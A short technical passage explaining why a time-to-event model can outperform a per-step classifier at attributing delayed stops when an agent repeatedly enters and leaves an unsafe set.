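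In this simple case, the analyst could get the same answer by subtracting the shortest possible delay from the classifier's estimate. That no longer works if the agent moves in and out of the unsafe set, because a late stop may come when the agent is already back in a safe state. A per-step classifier would learn to label that state unsafe, whereas a model of the whole run can attribute the stop to an earlier step. A time-to-event model is therefore most likely to outperform a classifier in a test where delays vary and the agent repeatedly enters and leaves the unsafe set, provided that the researchers measure the delays separately.
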